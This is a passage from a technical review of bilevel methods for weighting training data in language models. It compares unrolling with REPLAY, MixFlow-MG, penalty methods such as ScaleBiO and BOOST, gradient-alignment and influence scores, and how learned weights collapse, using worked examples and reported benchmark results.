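| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | About 20 | 11 | Much more repeated training |

For the billion-parameter model, setting $k = 32$ reduces storage from 12 terabytes to under 0.8 terabytes. The method also needs more computation, since a backward pass through a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues add that their implementation needs higher-precision arithmetic and cannot use some of the specialised software that makes ordinary training fast.

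### Reducing the memory for each step

REPLAY limits how many states must be saved, but differentiating through even one step of a large model can exhaust a chip's memory. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian et al., 2025) addresses this with a method called MixFlow-MG.

Software can compute derivatives in two modes. Reverse mode saves the intermediate results of a calculation and works back from the output. Training usually uses it because one backward pass gives the derivative for every parameter. Forward mode computes the derivative alongside the calculation and doesn't need to save those results, but each pass gives the derivative in only one direction.

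A training step already contains a reverse-mode gradient. Standard software differentiates through it by applying reverse mode again, so it saves the intermediate results of the gradient calculation as well. But the recurrence for $a_t$ only needs the product of $H_t$ and one known vector $a$. Because the Hessian is symmetric, this product is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the parameters move along $a$:

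$$H_t\,a = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\nabla_\theta G(\theta_t + \varepsilon a, w)\Big|_{\varepsilon = 0}.$$

This is a derivative in one direction, so forward mode can compute it with much less memory. MixFlow-MG uses forward mode for this derivative and reverse mode for the rest, and it computes the derivatives with respect to the weights in a similar way. The result is the same apart from rounding. The programmer only has to change a few lines of code to make the training gradient a separate input to the optimiser step.

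Kemaev and colleagues tested 135 configurations on each of three tasks, one of which used a network to compute a weight for each example. The language models had 57 to 306 million parameters, and the horizon was 2, 4 or 8 steps. In 80% of the configurations, the method cut working memory by about 75% or more. It reduced time by a median of 12%. In a separate comparison on models of up to 16 billion parameters, the method needed about a tenth of the standard method's working memory on GPUs for the largest models, although the standard method would not have fitted on any existing chip at that size.

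These figures exclude the saved states, which still take more memory as the horizon grows. MixFlow-MG and REPLAY therefore solve different parts of the problem. Calian and colleagues used MixFlow-MG to train DataRater with 400-million-parameter language models. They also used it when fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model, but only by updating a small set of added parameters. Even then, fitting it into memory took careful tuning. It remains unclear whether the approach can scale to full training of the largest models. Penalty methods avoid the second derivatives.

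### When an exact hypergradient is useless

Even with enough memory, an exact hypergradient may not help. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, the hypergradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for choosing better settings. One possible cause is that each backward step of the recurrence multiplies $a$ by $I - \eta H_t$. If this stretches some direction by 10% at every step, the component of $a$ in that direction grows by a factor of about $10^{41}$ over 1,000 steps, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number.

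Even a finite hypergradient can be misleading if the validation loss rises and falls sharply as the weights change, because its slope at one point is then a poor guide to the effect of a useful step. A function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. A gradient step of size $1/\beta$ always lowers such a function unless the gradient is already zero. In the two-source example, let $x$ be the weight moved from B to A. The validation loss is $(1 - 10x)^2/2$, so $\beta = 100$ and the gradient at $x = 0$ is −10. A step of size 1/100 moves 0.1 of weight, which gives the best weights. For a neural network, $\beta$ may be so large that steps guaranteed to lower the loss are too small to be useful.

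Engstrom and colleagues call training metasmooth when the trained model responds smoothly to changes in the settings. To measure this, they train three times: once with the original settings, once with a small change, and once with twice that change. Let $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ be the resulting models. The score is

$$\hat S = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_k d_k}\, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\theta^{(1)}_j - \theta^{(0)}_j\right) \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\theta^{(2)}_j - \theta^{(1)}_j\right), \qquad d_j = \left|\theta^{(2)}_j - \theta^{(0)}_j\right|.$$

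A parameter counts in favour of smoothness if it moves in the same direction both times and against it if it reverses. Parameters with larger net movements count more. Suppose one parameter moves by 0.2 and then 0.1, while another moves by 0.2 and then −0.1. Their net movements are 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is $(0.3 - 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5$. A score of 1 means that every parameter moved in the same direction both times. The measure doesn't require a hypergradient, so developers can use it to compare training recipes before computing one.

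In tests on a small image classifier, standard recipes scored poorly. Three changes consistently improved the score: making the network wider, normalising the signals in each layer before the activation function instead of after it, and scaling down the final output. The smoothest recipes were nearly as accurate as the best ones. Hypergradients were also more effective at changing the validation loss when the score was higher.

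For language models and image-text models, the main change was to add a small constant inside the square root in Adam. This optimiser divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero, so without the constant, parameters with tiny gradients can make the hypergradient become extremely large. Learning rates that were much too high or too low also made training less smooth.

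Most of this evidence comes from altering the pixels of training images, so it is less certain which changes matter most for data weights. Data chosen under a smooth recipe may also not suit the recipe the developer wants to use. In one case, though, images altered to damage a smooth classifier caused most of the same damage to a standard one.

### Selecting data with REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues used these tools to choose how many copies of each example to include in a training set. A count must be a whole number, so they couldn't differentiate with respect to it. Instead, they trained a model with the current counts and, at one late step, added a term to the loss for each example in the pool, with a weight of zero. The derivative with respect to each weight estimates whether another copy of that example would help. They lowered the counts of harmful examples by one, raised the counts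 of helpful ones by one, and trained a new model. Each update changed only part of the dataset.

Engstrom and colleagues first tested their method on DataComp-small, a competition in which everyone trains the same image-text model and only the choice of data differs. The pool has 12.8 million captioned images, of which about 80% were still available to download. The score is the average over 38 benchmarks. For 27 of them, they could draw validation examples from data outside the test set, and they set aside more examples for choosing the method's settings.

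Training on the selected data improved on training on the whole pool by about twice as much as the previous best entry did, and it overtook that entry after only a few updates. This is a large gain on a competitive benchmark. However, most of the validation data came from the same datasets as the tests, so the result shows that hypergradients can fit training data to known tasks. It is weaker evidence that the selected data is better in general.

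The second test was fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, by training a small set of added parameters. The data pool had 270,679 examples of instructions and answers. The targets were MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The comparison included LESS, an earlier method that selects data for a target task.

| Training data | BBH accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
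|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected with hypergradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The MMLU gain is small, but the test has 18,721 questions, so the gain is unlikely to come from which questions were chosen. The BBH test has only 920 questions, so each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Comparing models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but a gain of 1.5 points is still weak evidence of an improvement. The validation sets had only 57 examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH, and Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of overfitting as the updates continued.

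Both experiments measured an example's effect only over the final steps of training. The DataComp experiment added the extra term at step 2,800 of 3,125, so the derivative covered the last 325 steps. For Gemma-2B, it covered the last 150 steps. REPLAY computed these derivatives exactly, but using them to set the counts assumes that an example useful late in training is also useful earlier.

### How long the horizon should be

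In most of their experiments, Driss and colleagues also avoid differentiating through a complete run. They divide a training run of $T$ steps into $K$ equal segments. After each segment, they compute the exact hypergradient through its $T/K$ steps, update the data weights, and continue training the same model. At the end of the run, they reset the model and start again with the learned data weights. With $K = 10$, ten updates take about as much compute as one update with $K = 1$.

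Their segments usually cover 5% to 10% of training. They report that results get significantly worse when $K$ approaches $T$, which makes each segment only about one step long, and suggest that this may explain some earlier disappointing results with learned weights. Calian and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tried horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps for DataRater, and two steps worked about as well as more. The size of the language models used to train the scorer made more difference than the horizon.

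The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Calian and colleagues | Driss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pretraining from scratch | Fine-tuning a reward model |
| Models in the inner loop | Eight, with 400 million parameters each | One, with about 500 million parameters |
| Data weights | From a neural scorer | One per example |
| Validation data | Same source as the training data | Science, maths and coding, unlike most of the training data |
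| Horizons compared | 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps | 1 step and a full run of 234 steps |
| Finding | Two steps about as good as more | One step significantly worse |

The findings are compatible. Driss and colleagues compared a single step with a full run of 234 steps, so they didn't test the range from two to eight. Calian and colleagues did not report any horizon above eight steps, which is less than 0.03% of the 30,000 steps it takes to train their 400-million-parameter models in full. Their result shows that performance is flat across very short horizons, but much longer ones might still do better.

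The comparison by Driss and colleagues isolates the effect of the horizon fairly well. Each training example appears once per run, and the update uses only the sign of the hypergradient, so each weight should move at most once per run, by the same amount, whichever horizon they use. The horizons therefore differ mainly in the direction they move the weights, and the single-step horizon probably moved many of them the wrong way.

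A short horizon might also suit DataRater better because its scorer learns from many documents at once, which averages out noise in individual hypergradients, and its 8,000 updates give it many chances to correct mistakes. DataRater also periodically restarts the language models, so the scorer learns from models at different stages of training. And when the validation data comes from the same source as the training data, much of the gain may come from removing garbled text, whose harm is probably detectable after a step or two. Finding general preferences that improve judgements about science may take longer. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

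### Bias from a short horizon

Research on learning rates gives reason to distrust short horizons. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) tuned the learning rate to minimize the loss after a limited number of steps. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, this produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

This happens because training is noisy and the loss is steeper in some directions than in others. Noise makes the parameters bounce around in the steep directions. A lower learning rate reduces this bouncing and immediately lowers the loss, but it also slows progress in the flat directions, which matters more in the long run. Wu and colleagues prove that the bias disappears in their model when there is only one parameter. The learning rate that is best for the next step is then also best for the whole run.

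Data weights are not learning rates. DataRater's weights sum to one in each batch, so the outer loop cannot simply shrink every update. But it can still favour examples that help immediately over examples that help later. The earlier model with two parameters has this problem. Starting from its minimum with a training step size of 1, the hypergradient for the example changes as follows:

| Horizon | Hypergradient | Effect on the example's weight |
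|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −0.90 | Increase |
| 2 steps | −0.80 | Increase |
| 8 steps | −0.23 | Increase |
| 100 steps | 5.3 | Decrease |
| No limit | 9 | Decrease |

Horizons of two and eight steps both give the wrong sign, so their agreement cannot rule out bias. The sign changes at 11 steps, when the harm in the flat direction exceeds the benefit in the steep one.

The two-source example has no flat direction, but a short horizon can still move the weights the wrong way at the start of training. Suppose the model starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains with equal weights and a step size of 0.1. It takes 16 steps to pass the target of 4. Following a hypergradient computed over a shorter run raises the weight on source B, because a stronger pull towards 10 brings the model to the target sooner. Following one computed over a longer run raises the weight on source A. Raising B's weight early is a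 mistake if the developer wants one set of weights for the whole run, but it does no harm if the weights can change during training, since the outer loop can switch to A later.

A direct test would be to learn weights for the same task with horizons of, say, 2, 20 and 200 steps, then train a new model with each set. It should also compare them using equal compute, since a shorter horizon allows more updates. Long segments are practical for small models. On about 77,000 preferences, Driss and colleagues needed 58.3 GPU-hours for four complete runs, after which their method gave a better result for the compute it used than the alternatives they plotted. For a similar fine-tuning project, segments of 5% to 10% of training are the safer choice. For a scorer trained on a huge corpus, a two-step horizon is a reasonable start, but it needs to be checked against one much longer than eight steps.

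## Methods that avoid second derivatives

Implicit differentiation and unrolling both need second derivatives of the training loss, which take a lot of computation for large models. Penalty methods need only first derivatives, but they require training a second copy of the model. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) says that penalty methods have extended bilevel optimization to larger problems.

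### The penalty method

For given weights $w$, let $u$ be the parameters that minimise the weighted training loss. Any other parameters $\theta$ have an excess loss of $G(\theta, w) - \min_u G(u, w)$. The excess is never negative, and it is zero only if $\theta$ also minimises the training loss. The bilevel problem requires it to be zero. The penalty method allows some excess but charges for it:

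$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\; F(\theta) + \lambda\Big(G(\theta, w) - \min_u G(u, w)\Big).$$

One copy of the model, $u$, trains only on the weighted data, while the other, $\theta$, trains on both that data and the validation set. A large $\lambda$ keeps $\theta$ close to $u$.

To update the weights, we differentiate with respect to $w_i$ after training both copies. A change in $w_i$ moves both copies slightly, but each is at the minimum of its own objective, so the movement has no first-order effect on the total. Only the direct effect through $G$ remains:

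$$\lambda\,\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(u)\big).$$

The outer loop therefore evaluates example $i$ on both copies and subtracts the losses. If $\theta$ has the lower loss, the derivative is negative and the example gains weight. Du and colleagues train their scorer using $\Delta_i$, which is the same difference with the opposite sign and without $\lambda$.

The penalty method approximates the hypergradient by training a second copy of the model instead of explicitly inverting the Hessian $H$. The validation loss $F$ moves $\theta$ away from $u$, and the penalty opposes this movement in proportion to the curvature $H$. For large $\lambda$, the two balance at $\theta - u \approx -H^{-1}\nabla F/\lambda$. This shift changes the loss on example $i$ by about $\nabla\ell_i \cdot (\theta - u)$, and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives $-\nabla\ell_i^\top H^{-1}\nabla F$, the formula from implicit differentiation.

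In the two-source example with equal weights, $u = 5$ and $\theta = (4 + 5\lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 9$, $\theta$ is 4.9. Source A's loss is 12.005 at $\theta$ and 12.5 at $u$, so the estimated derivative for A is $9 \times (12.005 - 12.5) = -4.455$. With $\lambda = 99$, the estimate is −4.945, close to the exact value of −5.

The last column of the table shows the method applied to the earlier two-parameter model, in which an example helps in a steep direction but does more harm in a flat one. This calculation assumes that the validation loss has curvature 1 in both directions and the example's own loss is linear.

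| $\lambda$ | $\theta$ | Source A | Source B | Two-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −2.375 | 2.625 | −0.40 |
| 9 | 4.9 | −4.455 | 4.545 | −0.07 |
| 99 | 4.99 | −4.945 | 4.955 | 3.98 |
| 999 | 4.999 | −4.995 | 4.995 | 8.09 |
| Exact | 5 | −5 | 5 | 9 |

In the two-source example, a small $\lambda$ makes the derivatives too small, but the outer loop still ends at weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In the two-parameter model, any $\lambda$ below 10 gives the derivative the wrong sign, because the validation loss dominates in the flat direction and stops $\theta$ from moving as far as it should. A small penalty therefore has much the same bias as a short horizon.

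### Why the penalty cannot simply be huge

Raising $\lambda$ reduces the bias but makes the problem harder to solve. In the two-parameter model, the objective for $\theta$ has curvatures of $\lambda + 1$ and $0.01\lambda + 1$. Their ratio is about 9 when $\lambda = 9$ and about 91 when $\lambda = 999$. The steep direction limits the step size, so a higher ratio means slower progress in the flatter direction. If the training loss were completely flat in some direction, the ratio would grow without limit as $\lambda$ increases.

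A large $\lambda$ also magnifies training errors, because it multiplies a small difference between two large losses. Suppose $u$ stops at 5.01 instead of 5. With $\lambda = 9$, the derivative for source A changes from −4.455 to −4.905. With $\lambda = 99$, it changes from −4.945 to −9.9, about twice the correct value. Random variation between training batches causes similar errors, so a larger penalty needs more accurate training of both copies.

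### ScaleBiO

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, applied the penalty method to language models of up to 32 billion parameters. They write the problem as

$$\min_{w,\,\theta}\,\max_u\; F(\theta) + \lambda\big(G(\theta, w) - G(u, w)\big).$$

Maximising over $u$ is the same as minimising its training loss, because $G(u, w)$ has a minus sign. ScaleBiO does not finish training either copy before it changes the weights. Each step has three updates:

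1. Move $u$ to lower the weighted training loss.
2. Move $\theta$ to lower the validation loss plus $\lambda$ times the weighted training loss.
3. Change the weights according to the difference between the two copies' losses.

Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 128 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Ordinary training with Adam would add a gradient and two running averages for every parameter, or another 384 gigabytes at the same precision. Pan and colleagues had 640 gigabytes across eight H100 chips, which also had to hold the intermediate results of training. To save memory, their method, ScaleBiO, uses LISA (layerwise importance sampling), which updates only some of a model's layers at a time. At each step, ScaleBiO picks one block of parameters at random in each copy, so only those blocks need gradients and running averages.

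ScaleBiO weights whole sources, using a softmax to make the weights sum to one. In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues learned the weights from a sample of each source, then drew a new training set in the learned proportions and fine-tuned the model on it. This fine-tuning matters for a fair test because $\theta$ has already been trained on the validation set.

Pan and colleagues tested on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) whether the method finds weights that are known in advance. In one test, the training set had equal amounts of English and Chinese, while the validation set was 60% Chinese and 40% English. The learned weights came close to 0.6 for Chinese and 0.4 for English, as the density ratio predicts. When they replaced all the answers in one source with a full stop, that source's weight fell almost to zero.

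### Results on larger models

For mathematics, Pan and colleagues drew 20,000 fine-tuning examples from ten sources containing 2.4 million. The outer loop used 1,400 validation examples from six datasets, two of which consist of mathematics problems. They compared their method with equal weights and with two methods that score individual examples, LESS and RHO-LOSS. LESS compares training gradients with validation gradients, and RHO-LOSS compares an example's loss under the current model with its loss under a reference model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and then on MATH (competition problems).

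| Model | Equal weights | RHO-LOSS | LESS | ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6 / 14.2 | 53.8 / 13.6 | 52.5 / 14.0 | 56.2 / 15.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 65.0 / 36.7 | 70.7 / 38.8 | 71.6 / 38.9 | 74.1 / 41.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3 / 24.8 | 56.9 / 25.0 | 57.9 / 28.3 | 59.4 / 30.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 78.1 / 54.0 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 87.1 / 59.8 |

ScaleBiO had the highest score in every row. It also came first for all three smaller models on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which another language model grades answers out of ten. Weights learned on Llama-3-8B raised the MT-Bench score of Llama-3-70B from 7.85 to 8.05, so a smaller model can serve as a proxy for a larger one in the same family.

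The learned weights are close to equal, which makes the results harder to interpret. For Qwen-2-7B, the three largest mathematics weights were 0.132, 0.125 and 0.102, compared with 0.1 under equal weighting. Learned weighting can therefore have changed the source of at most about 7% of the 20,000 examples, yet GSM8K accuracy rose by 9.1 points. Pan and colleagues report one result per setting, so some of this gain may depend on which examples they happened to draw.

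The conversation experiment raises a similar doubt. Pan and colleagues included nine translated datasets as irrelevant sources. For Gemma-2-9B, the three largest weights went to the Portuguese, Korean and Italian ones, but the model still scored 7.51, compared with 5.31 for equal weights. Pan and colleagues suggest that models need different data because their pretraining differed. The weights may also have been partly arbitrary, and many mixtures might have worked.

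Du and colleagues later compared LESS with a version of ScaleBiO that gives each example its own weight. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 selected examples. GSM8K accuracy averaged 21.3% with LESS, 17.1% with ScaleBiO and 15.2% with random selection. This reverses the order Pan and colleagues found but doesn't contradict their result for source weights. The per-example version has far more weights to learn and can select only from the examples it was trained on.

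### What the convergence theorem covers

Pan and colleagues prove that ScaleBiO approaches a point where the hypergradient is zero if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity means that the loss has curvature of at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. The training losses of large neural networks are not strongly convex. The proof bounds the distance between the penalised model and the true minimum by a constant divided by $\mu\lambda$, so the bound grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches zero, and the guarantee is lost.

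The guaranteed rate is also slow. Halving the bound on the size of the hypergradient takes $2^7 = 128$ times as many steps. The theorem sets $\lambda$ to the seventh root of the number of steps, so the value of 100 that Pan and colleagues used for their larger conversation models would correspond to $10^{14}$ steps. A zero hypergradient does not guarantee the best weights, even when the training loss is strongly convex, although their abstract says the method "ensures the optimality of the learned data weights". The case for using ScaleBiO on language models therefore depends on the experiments.

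### Weighting synthetic conversations

*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* uses the penalty method to weight individual conversations instead of sources. Its method, BOOST, trains models for three multi-turn tasks: Twenty Questions, negotiating the price of a car, and shopping on a simulated website. For each real training conversation, the model to be fine-tuned generates a synthetic one by keeping the first two steps and writing the rest of both sides. A small network computes the weights, and the validation set contains only real conversations.

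In one shopping test with little real data, Llama-3-8B scored 0.24 out of 1 after training on real conversations and 0.23 when unweighted synthetic conversations were added. With learned weights, it scored 0.32 on the real conversations alone and 0.40 on the combined set, with standard errors of about 0.03. The synthetic conversations helped less when there was more real data. Learned weights on real data alone beat BOOST in three of six settings.

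These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the weights. The penalty method trains $\theta$ directly on the validation conversations, which come from the same task categories as the test, whereas the unweighted models train on other categories. For the shopping task, the penalty also starts at only 0.1, so the validation loss initially dominates the training of $\theta$.

Comparing BOOST with ScaleBiO's source weights is fairer, since both methods use the same validation data. BOOST did better in five of six settings with little real data. It scored 0.40 against 0.35 in the same shopping test and 3.46 against 2.80 in one version of Twenty Questions. This supports Du and colleagues' objection that domain weights are too coarse.

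BOOST saves memory by sharing most of the model between $\theta$ and $u$ and keeping two copies of only the small output layers that estimate future reward. The extra overhead is negligible, but the difference in losses then captures only how the data weights affect those output layers.

The two copies can also drift apart. BOOST copies $u$ into $\theta$ before each round, then updates $u$, $\theta$ and the weights in turn. In a shopping test, the training losses of the two copies differed by 0.5%, and the reward was 0.43. Without the copying step, the losses differed by 44.5% and the reward fell to 0.27. The difference between the copies' losses on an example then mostly reflects incomplete training, so it is a poor measure of whether the example is useful.

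### One-step gradient alignment

The approximation that takes the least compute unrolls a single training step, which reduces the hypergradient to $-\eta\,\nabla\ell_i \cdot \nabla F$. An example gains weight when its gradient aligns with the validation gradient. The method needs no second trained model, but it ignores curvature and all training after that step.

*MetaOPD* (2026) is an example from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The method makes a trial update of the small model, measures the validation loss, and uses the result to adjust a network that weights individual tokens (words or parts of words). The real update then treats the token weights as fixed.

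Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *META-LORA*, reduce the memory needed to compare gradients. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors, $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. The inner product of two such matrices is

$$\langle \delta_1 x_1^\top,\; \delta_2 x_2^\top \rangle = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)(x_1 \cdot x_2).$$

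For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means comparing vectors with 8,192 numbers in total instead of matrices with nearly 17 million. Li and colleagues also limit the calculation to small added matrices and report as little as 4% extra memory.

### Influence scores

Influence scores estimate how much each training example affects a model's predictions, and several of them use the same inner product. TracIn adds it up over saved points in a training run:

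$$\text{score}_i = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla F(\theta_t).$$

The exact unrolled formula has the same form, but it replaces $\nabla F(\theta_t)$ with a vector that accounts for all later steps. TRAK compresses gradients with random projections and adds a correction that plays a role similar to that of the inverse Hessian. LESS adapts the inner product to the Adam optimiser.

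These methods usually score the data once, using one model or one training run, and select the highest-scoring examples. A bilevel method recomputes the scores as the weights change. In the two-source example with equal weights, the inner product is 5 for source A and −5 for source B. Keeping only the higher-scoring source gives $\theta = 0$ and a target loss of 8, compared with 0.5 for equal weights. An outer loop that takes small steps would move some weight to A and recompute the scores. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the validation gradient is zero, so both scores are zero and the loop stops.

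In practice, selection is less extreme because the chosen examples usually come from many sources. LESS beat the per-example version of ScaleBiO in the comparison by Du and colleagues, so repeated updates do not guarantee better data. A single ranking is also easier to run, which makes it a sensible baseline for any bilevel method.

### Comparing the costs

Another way to avoid second derivatives is to retrain the model after changing one weight at a time. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* does this with LeGo-BiO, which measures how far the trained parameters move and multiplies that movement by the exact validation gradient. In the two-source example, raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.51 while leaving B's at 0.5 moves $\theta$ from 5 to about 4.95, and the estimated derivative is −4.95. LeGo-BiO works even when the training loss is unknown, but one pass over $m$ weights takes $m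 + 1$ training runs, which is three for two sources and 155,578 for the largest set of preferences that Driss and colleagues weighted.

Penalty methods need less computation but still add substantial work. Du and colleagues count two backward passes through the model for each weight update in ScaleBiO, compared with three for a common version of one-step unrolling. SEAL, a related method for safety data, drops the second copy of the model and needs only one backward pass, but loses some accuracy. In Du and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, per-example ScaleBiO took 59.8 hours and 188 gigabytes of memory. Their method, which trains the two copies one after the other on a quarter of the data, took 13.4 hours and 157 gigabytes.

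The model sizes in the table come from examples of large tests. They are not strictly comparable, because some tests trained only a small set of added parameters.

| Method | Memory | Computation | Main source of bias | Large test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | One model and a few vectors of the same size | Repeated Hessian-vector products | Training not at a minimum, or an inexact inverse | 1 billion parameters (*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*) |
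| Exact unrolling with REPLAY | Tens of saved states | Several runs of training, plus second derivatives | None for the steps covered | 2 billion, added parameters only (Engstrom and colleagues) |
| Unrolling a few steps | One saved state per step | Second derivatives at each step | Ignores later effects | 27 billion, added parameters only (Calian and colleagues) |
| Penalty method | Two models, reduced by LISA or sharing | Two backward passes per weight update | Penalty too small, or copies not fully trained | 32 billion (Pan and colleagues) |
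| Retraining for each weight | The trained models being compared | One training run per weight, plus one | Finite changes and inexact training | 1 billion (*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*) |
| One-step alignment | As little as 4% extra | Up to three backward passes per weight update | Ignores curvature and later steps | 0.5 billion (Driss and colleagues) |
| Ranking once with LESS | Compressed gradients for every example | A short training run and a gradient for every example | Same as one-step alignment, and scores go out of date | 9 billion (Pan and colleagues) |

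## Step sizes, sparse weights and non-unique solutions

The hypergradient describes how a fully trained model would respond to a change in the data weights, so in principle the outer loop should retrain the model after every update. This takes too much computation for a large model. Most methods instead use a warm start, training the current model for a few more steps with the new data weights before updating them again. However, the hypergradient is then computed from a model that is not fully trained with the current data weights.

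### When the weights outrun the model

A common outer update, mirror descent, multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its hypergradient $h_i$, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{-\gamma h_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\gamma h_j}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the outer step size. In the two-source example, suppose the model stays frozen at $\theta = 5$. The hypergradient then stays at $(-5, 5)$ whatever the weights are. With $\gamma = 0.1$, every step multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by about 2.7, and after ten steps B's weight is below 0.0001. The outer loop should have stopped at 0.6 on A, but the hypergradient never shrinks. A new model trained on the final weights ends at $\theta = 0$ with a target loss of 8, compared with 0.5 for equal weights.

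Training the model slowly does not solve the problem. The next table shows results when the model and the data weights are both updated at every step, with an inner step size of 0.01 for the model and an outer step size of 0.1 for the weights.

| Step | $\theta$ | Weight on B | Target loss | Target loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.85 | 0.008 | 0.36 | 7.68 |
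| 10 | 4.61 | 0.0002 | 0.19 | 7.99 |
| 24 | 4.01 | 0.000002 | 0.00 | 8.00 |

At step 24 the model is almost perfect, even though the weights are still almost useless. A developer who watched only the validation loss would stop here and save both. If the run continues, $\theta$ falls to about 3 before the weight shifts to B, and the updates then oscillate indefinitely. Near the best weights, each step multiplies the oscillation's size by $\sqrt{1 - \rho + 24\rho\gamma}$, where $\rho$ is the inner step size, so the updates can converge only if $\gamma$ is below 1/24. With $\gamma = 0.0001$ the model and the weights approach their best values smoothly, but $\theta$ is still slightly above 4 after 1,000 steps.

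### Slow weights and fast weights

Ivanova and Ablin analysed these dynamics for models whose training loss has a single minimum. They let both step sizes shrink toward zero at a fixed ratio, which turns the updates into a pair of differential equations, and studied the two extremes of that ratio. If the data weights move much more slowly than the model, the model stays close to $\theta^*(w)$, and the weights follow the path they would take with full retraining. If the weights move much faster, they settle before the model has changed, and the model then trains on those settled weights. The second result assumes that the weights settle, but in some simulations they oscillated.

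The settled weights are usually sparse, meaning most are zero. For example, suppose every example's loss has the same Hessian and the model is frozen. Each hypergradient $h_i$ is then constant, and after time $t$ the weight of example $i$ is proportional to its initial weight times $e^{-t h_i}$. The example with the most negative hypergradient eventually gets all the weight. (The printed proposition assigns it to the example with the largest coefficient, but the formula in its proof shows that this is a sign error.) Two examples with hypergradients of −1.00 and −0.99 are almost equally useful, but if they start with equal weights, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second by $t = 1{,}000$.

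When the Hessians differ, the hypergradients change with the weights, and more than one example can keep a non-zero weight. Ivanova and Ablin show that for a model with $p$ parameters, the weights can in general converge only to points where at most $p$ of them are non-zero. At such a point, all examples with non-zero weight must have the same hypergradient, since otherwise the update would still shift weight between them. Each hypergradient is the inner product of the example's gradient with a shared vector of $p$ numbers. Those $p$ numbers can make up to $p$ inner products equal, but no more unless the gradients happen to lie in a common hyperplane.

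This bound is uninformative when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples, as language models normally do. The result for equal Hessians still holds, because it does not depend on $p$. It also applies to one-step alignment and the penalty method, whose estimated hypergradients do not depend on the weights while the model parameters are fixed. The same formula therefore holds, and a single example ends up with all the weight. This result requires the weights to share a fixed total. Driss and colleagues change each weight separately, by the same amount per update, so one example cannot displace the rest in this way.

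Convergence theorems for warm-started methods do not rule out collapse either. They require the weights to change slowly enough relative to the model, but nobody can compute the required margin in practice. They also guarantee convergence only to a stationary point, where the hypergradient gives no further direction to move, and some sparse weightings are stationary points.

### How wide the safe range is

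Ivanova and Ablin first tested this on 500 training points from two clusters, each following a different linear rule, with validation points from only one cluster. The warm-started weights collapsed even when they replaced mirror descent with ordinary gradient descent on unconstrained parameters, so the multiplicative update is not the only cause. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the weights distinguished the right cluster from the other and were not yet sparse. A model fully trained on those weights would have done well, but the jointly trained model lagged behind, and the weights had collapsed by the time it converged.

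Ivanova and Ablin's larger test used 8,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 90% of them with wrong labels. Each wrong label was chosen at random from the other nine digits, so all ten labels were equally likely for any image. A model trained with equal weights reached about 10% accuracy. They trained a linear classifier for 12,000 steps with many different ratios of the outer step size to the inner one.

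| Outer step size / inner step size | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Weights hardly move, and accuracy stays near 10% |
| 0.1 to 100 | Weights pick out the 800 correct labels, and accuracy is close to training on those alone |
| Above 100 | Weights become very sparse, and accuracy falls |

The working range covers a factor of 1,000, but a ratio of 0.1 took about 1,000 times as long to converge as a ratio of 100, so the fast settings are right next to the ones that fail. At the highest ratios, a single image had all the weight. Accuracy was still much higher than one image could explain, because the model had learned from better data weights earlier in the run.

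A linear classifier for ten digits has 7,840 coefficients, one per pixel and digit, so the bound of $p$ non-zero weights would allow nearly all 8,000 weights to stay non-zero. Far fewer did, which is another reason not to assume that a large $p$ prevents collapse.

### When training has many solutions

A second difficulty is that $\theta^*(w)$ is usually not unique for large networks. Models with the same minimum training loss can perform very differently on the validation set, and which one training finds depends on the initial parameters.

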